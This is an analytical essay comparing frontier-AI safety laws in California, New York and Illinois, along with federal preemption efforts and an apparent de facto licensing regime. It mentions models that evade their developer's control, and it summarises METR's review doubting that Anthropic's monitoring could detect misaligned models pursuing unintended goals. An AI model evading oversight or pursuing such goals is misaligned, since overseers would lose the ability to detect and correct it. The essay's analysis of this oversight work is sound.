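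RAISE's fines may also have come from SB 1047. They are up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, which match SB 1047's 10% and 30% of training cost for a $100 million model, the cheapest it covered. New York may have had other reasons for choosing these amounts, but fixed fines are simpler to apply than a percentage of a training cost that only the developer knows.

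RAISE also prohibited a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It did not include SB 1047's audits, although RAISE as introduced had referred to an audit report and included protections for employees.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the condition that legislators would rewrite it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Ha's *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (2025) reported that her changes followed lobbying by the technology industry. Both explanations could be true, since the "unreasonable risk" test was vague for a company deciding on a release date and could also have stopped the release.

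The rewrite, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed and replaced the 2025 article. JD Supra reports that New York's leaders used California's act as the framework, and the wording confirms it. The definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, and nearly all of the ten topics that a safety framework must cover, match California's word for word, apart from details such as "fifty" for "50".

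New York's new text appears to contain a copying error. California put the duty to send summaries of internal risk assessments to the state in its transparency section, and a later clause that keeps those summaries secret refers to that section. New York moved the duty to its reporting section, but its secrecy clause still refers to the transparency section.

By copying California, New York lost:

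- the ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk;
- the attorney general's right to see a nearly unredacted safety protocol;
- the duty to keep test records detailed enough for someone else to repeat the tests;
- court orders as a remedy, and nine-tenths of the maximum fine;
- coverage of models trained on a larger model's outputs, if they cost more than $5 million in computing.

The revision also made the law stricter in some ways. The 2025 version applied to harms to at least 100 people, while California's definition starts at more than 50 and includes models that evade their developer's control. Developers must now publish a report with each new model and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally.

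New York copied California's replacement law but also added to it. It kept the 72 hours and the phrase about "reasonable belief", both of which California had discarded. It also requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic, which California doesn't. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the scheme at the developers' expense and can write further rules. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the office before operating in the state and renew it every two years. The statement covers matters such as ownership and contacts, and the act doesn't let the office refuse a statement because a model is dangerous.

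New York's amended act keeps the 2025 act's 72-hour reporting deadline but narrows what developers must report. The 2025 act would have required them to report a theft of model weights. The amended act uses California's definition of an incident, which covers such a theft only if someone is hurt.

### Illinois restored the audit

Illinois legislators also worked from California's text. One early bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026), took the title of California's law and its public computing cluster, which it renamed "ILCompute". The bill that passed, SB 315, repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk (Illinois General Assembly, *SB0315*). Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describes SB 315 as modelled on the California and New York laws.

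The Illinois law also requires large frontier developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year from 1 January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes this as a duty with "no analog in California or New York law". That is true of the laws in force, but SB 1047, an earlier version of SB 53 and RAISE as introduced all included audits. Legislators in both states took them out. Another Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, had also proposed audits. Illinois will start them two years earlier than California had once planned.

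| Question | SB 53 | RAISE as passed, 2025 | RAISE as amended, 2026 | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million; lighter duties for smaller ones | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | As in California | As in California |
| Trigger | Meeting the thresholds; each new model; an incident, within 15 days | Deploying a model; an incident, within 72 hours | As in California, but with 72 hours for incidents | Meeting the thresholds; an incident, within 72 hours |
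| Who checks | No outside check required | State officials, who could ask for the full protocol | A new state office with power to make rules | An independent auditor, yearly from 2028 |
| What is published | The framework, and a risk summary for each new model | The protocol, with redactions | As in California, plus a list of large developers | The framework |
| What happens on failure | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $10 million, then $30 million, and court orders | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

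In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for these fines. California, New York (under its amended act) and Illinois all shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

In a compliance audit, the auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised in its framework, but a company that promises weak tests and runs them has complied. SB 1047's auditor would have had more to examine, because that bill also required reasonable care to prevent critical harm.

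### What publication achieves

The laws let states enforce what had been voluntary promises. A large developer can be fined for ignoring its own framework or for making misleading statements about following it. In a letter quoted in the committee's analysis, Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because companies might otherwise "dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes to compete.

But each company writes its own promises. According to the committee, the bill prescribes no particular standards and "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A company that had promised to stop training above some threshold could delete the promise, as long as it published the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. Specific promises are also the easiest to break, so a cautious lawyer would advise the company to make vague ones. Even for the smallest company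 that can be fined, the maximum fine is only 0.2% of annual revenue.

The case for making AI companies publish risk assessments is that they know more about the risks than anyone else. California's working group compared them with tobacco firms that knew smoking caused cancer and concealed it. Outsiders can test a published assessment, and employees can check their employer's conduct against it.

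An outside review can expose weaknesses in a company's risk assessment even when the reviewer agrees with its conclusion. Anthropic published a risk report that judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning ones that pursue goals their developer didn't intend, to be low as of July 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and helped develop the idea of company safety policies in 2023, assessed that judgment in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). METR tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

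Some of METR's doubts came from examples withheld from the public version of the report, which led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The state laws allow such gaps. Developers can redact trade secrets and security details if they describe the kind of information removed and the reason, and the summaries about internal use are confidential from the start.

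I don't think the METR review counts against publication, since without a report there would have been no claim to review. But it shows that the useful check came from a qualified outsider with access to unpublished material, and none of the three laws requires a company to give an outsider that access for such a review. California only requires companies to disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved. Illinois's auditor will have to check whether Anthropic followed its framework. METR asked the harder question of whether the evidence supported the conclusion, and a company could follow its framework and still reach a conclusion its evidence doesn't support. California's ban on misleading statements would not clearly apply in that case, because it exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith.

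From January 2027, California's emergency services office must publish a yearly summary of reported incidents, without naming companies. New York's summaries will start a year later.

### Washington's attempts to override the states

The federal government has no comparable law and has repeatedly tried to stop states from having one. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. In December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

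Members of Congress then began to offer federal rules in exchange for limits on state laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, while requiring large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would also require twice-yearly audits of the leading developers, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about the dangers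 of advanced AI.

A Senate draft reported in September went further. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and again override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The draft would bring back the central idea of SB 1047 at the national level. None of these proposals has become law.

Meanwhile, a Trump administration executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government gets access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's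 New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice.

The argument is persuasive about the effect, since a company that has seen a competitor lose its best products for almost three weeks will probably treat a voluntary review as compulsory. But a proper licensing system has published criteria, a formal decision and a way to appeal, and in November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Washington can apparently hold back a model without explaining its test to the public. California can make a company explain its own tests but has no power to hold back the model. Other governments could easily copy California's statute, but they would have trouble copying the unpublished federal procedure.

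So far there is little sign that state rules have entered federal or international ones. The House draft's similarities to state law, which are California's word "catastrophic" and audits like those in Illinois, are weak evidence of influence. Pritzker had not yet signed SB 315 when the draft came out, and companies and researchers were using the same vocabulary years earlier. The EU code came out two months before California enacted SB 53, so it cannot have drawn on the finished law. The documented influence is from the EU to California, since SB 53 took inspiration from the EU AI Act, according to the committee's analysis.

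California and New York have prepared for a federal rule on incident reporting. Each can designate a federal standard at least as strict as its own and let companies comply with that instead. Companies would still have to send New York a copy of each report.

### The patchwork objection

Technology companies and their trade associations argue that fifty sets of rules would be expensive and confusing, and that these risks should be handled nationally. Even Anthropic, in its letter supporting SB 53, wrote that it would prefer federal rules to a "patchwork" of state ones, but that AI development would not pause until Washington acted. The objection is more serious because each law, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring, applies to any developer whose models people in that state can use, which in practice means every major developer in the world.

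For now, though, the three states' laws are very similar. A developer can write one framework and publish it once. It can meet all three incident deadlines by reporting within 72 hours, though to different offices. The remaining extra work, New York's disclosure statement and fees and the Illinois audit, is modest for a company with revenue over $500 million. The bills that copied New York City's hiring audit would have been a better example of a patchwork, because they called for testing different things.

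The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations urged the committee considering SB 53 to regulate risky models whatever the size of the company, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek as proof that small firms can build powerful ones. This is a good point, and California's own working group had also cautioned against thresholds based on company size. But it is an odd one from groups that wanted a lighter law, because following it would bring more companies under the full duties. The groups also wanted companies to have 60 days to correct violations before any fine, and called a $1 million fine excessive for "a possible paperwork error".

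The usual argument for state laws is that states can try different rules and learn from the results. Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York's governor, Hochul, followed it. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, suggested that aligned laws might stand up better to a federal override. That is probably right politically, but three states with the same text are testing roughly one set of rules. New York repealed the only enacted ban on releasing a dangerous model about three months after Hochul signed it, so nobody will learn whether its "unreasonable risk" standard was as unworkable as she feared.

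The Illinois audit requirement will show whether enough qualified auditors exist and whether they find anything. Legislators in other states who wait for the first reports will have evidence that the states that copied New York City's and Colorado's laws didn't have. A three-year federal freeze starting in 2027 could stop the requirement before the first audit.

The states have been less willing to let cities and counties experiment with their own AI rules. California's SB 53 overrides any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Illinois reserves all AI regulation to the state, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so Chicago may no longer be able to pass a hiring-audit law like New York City's.
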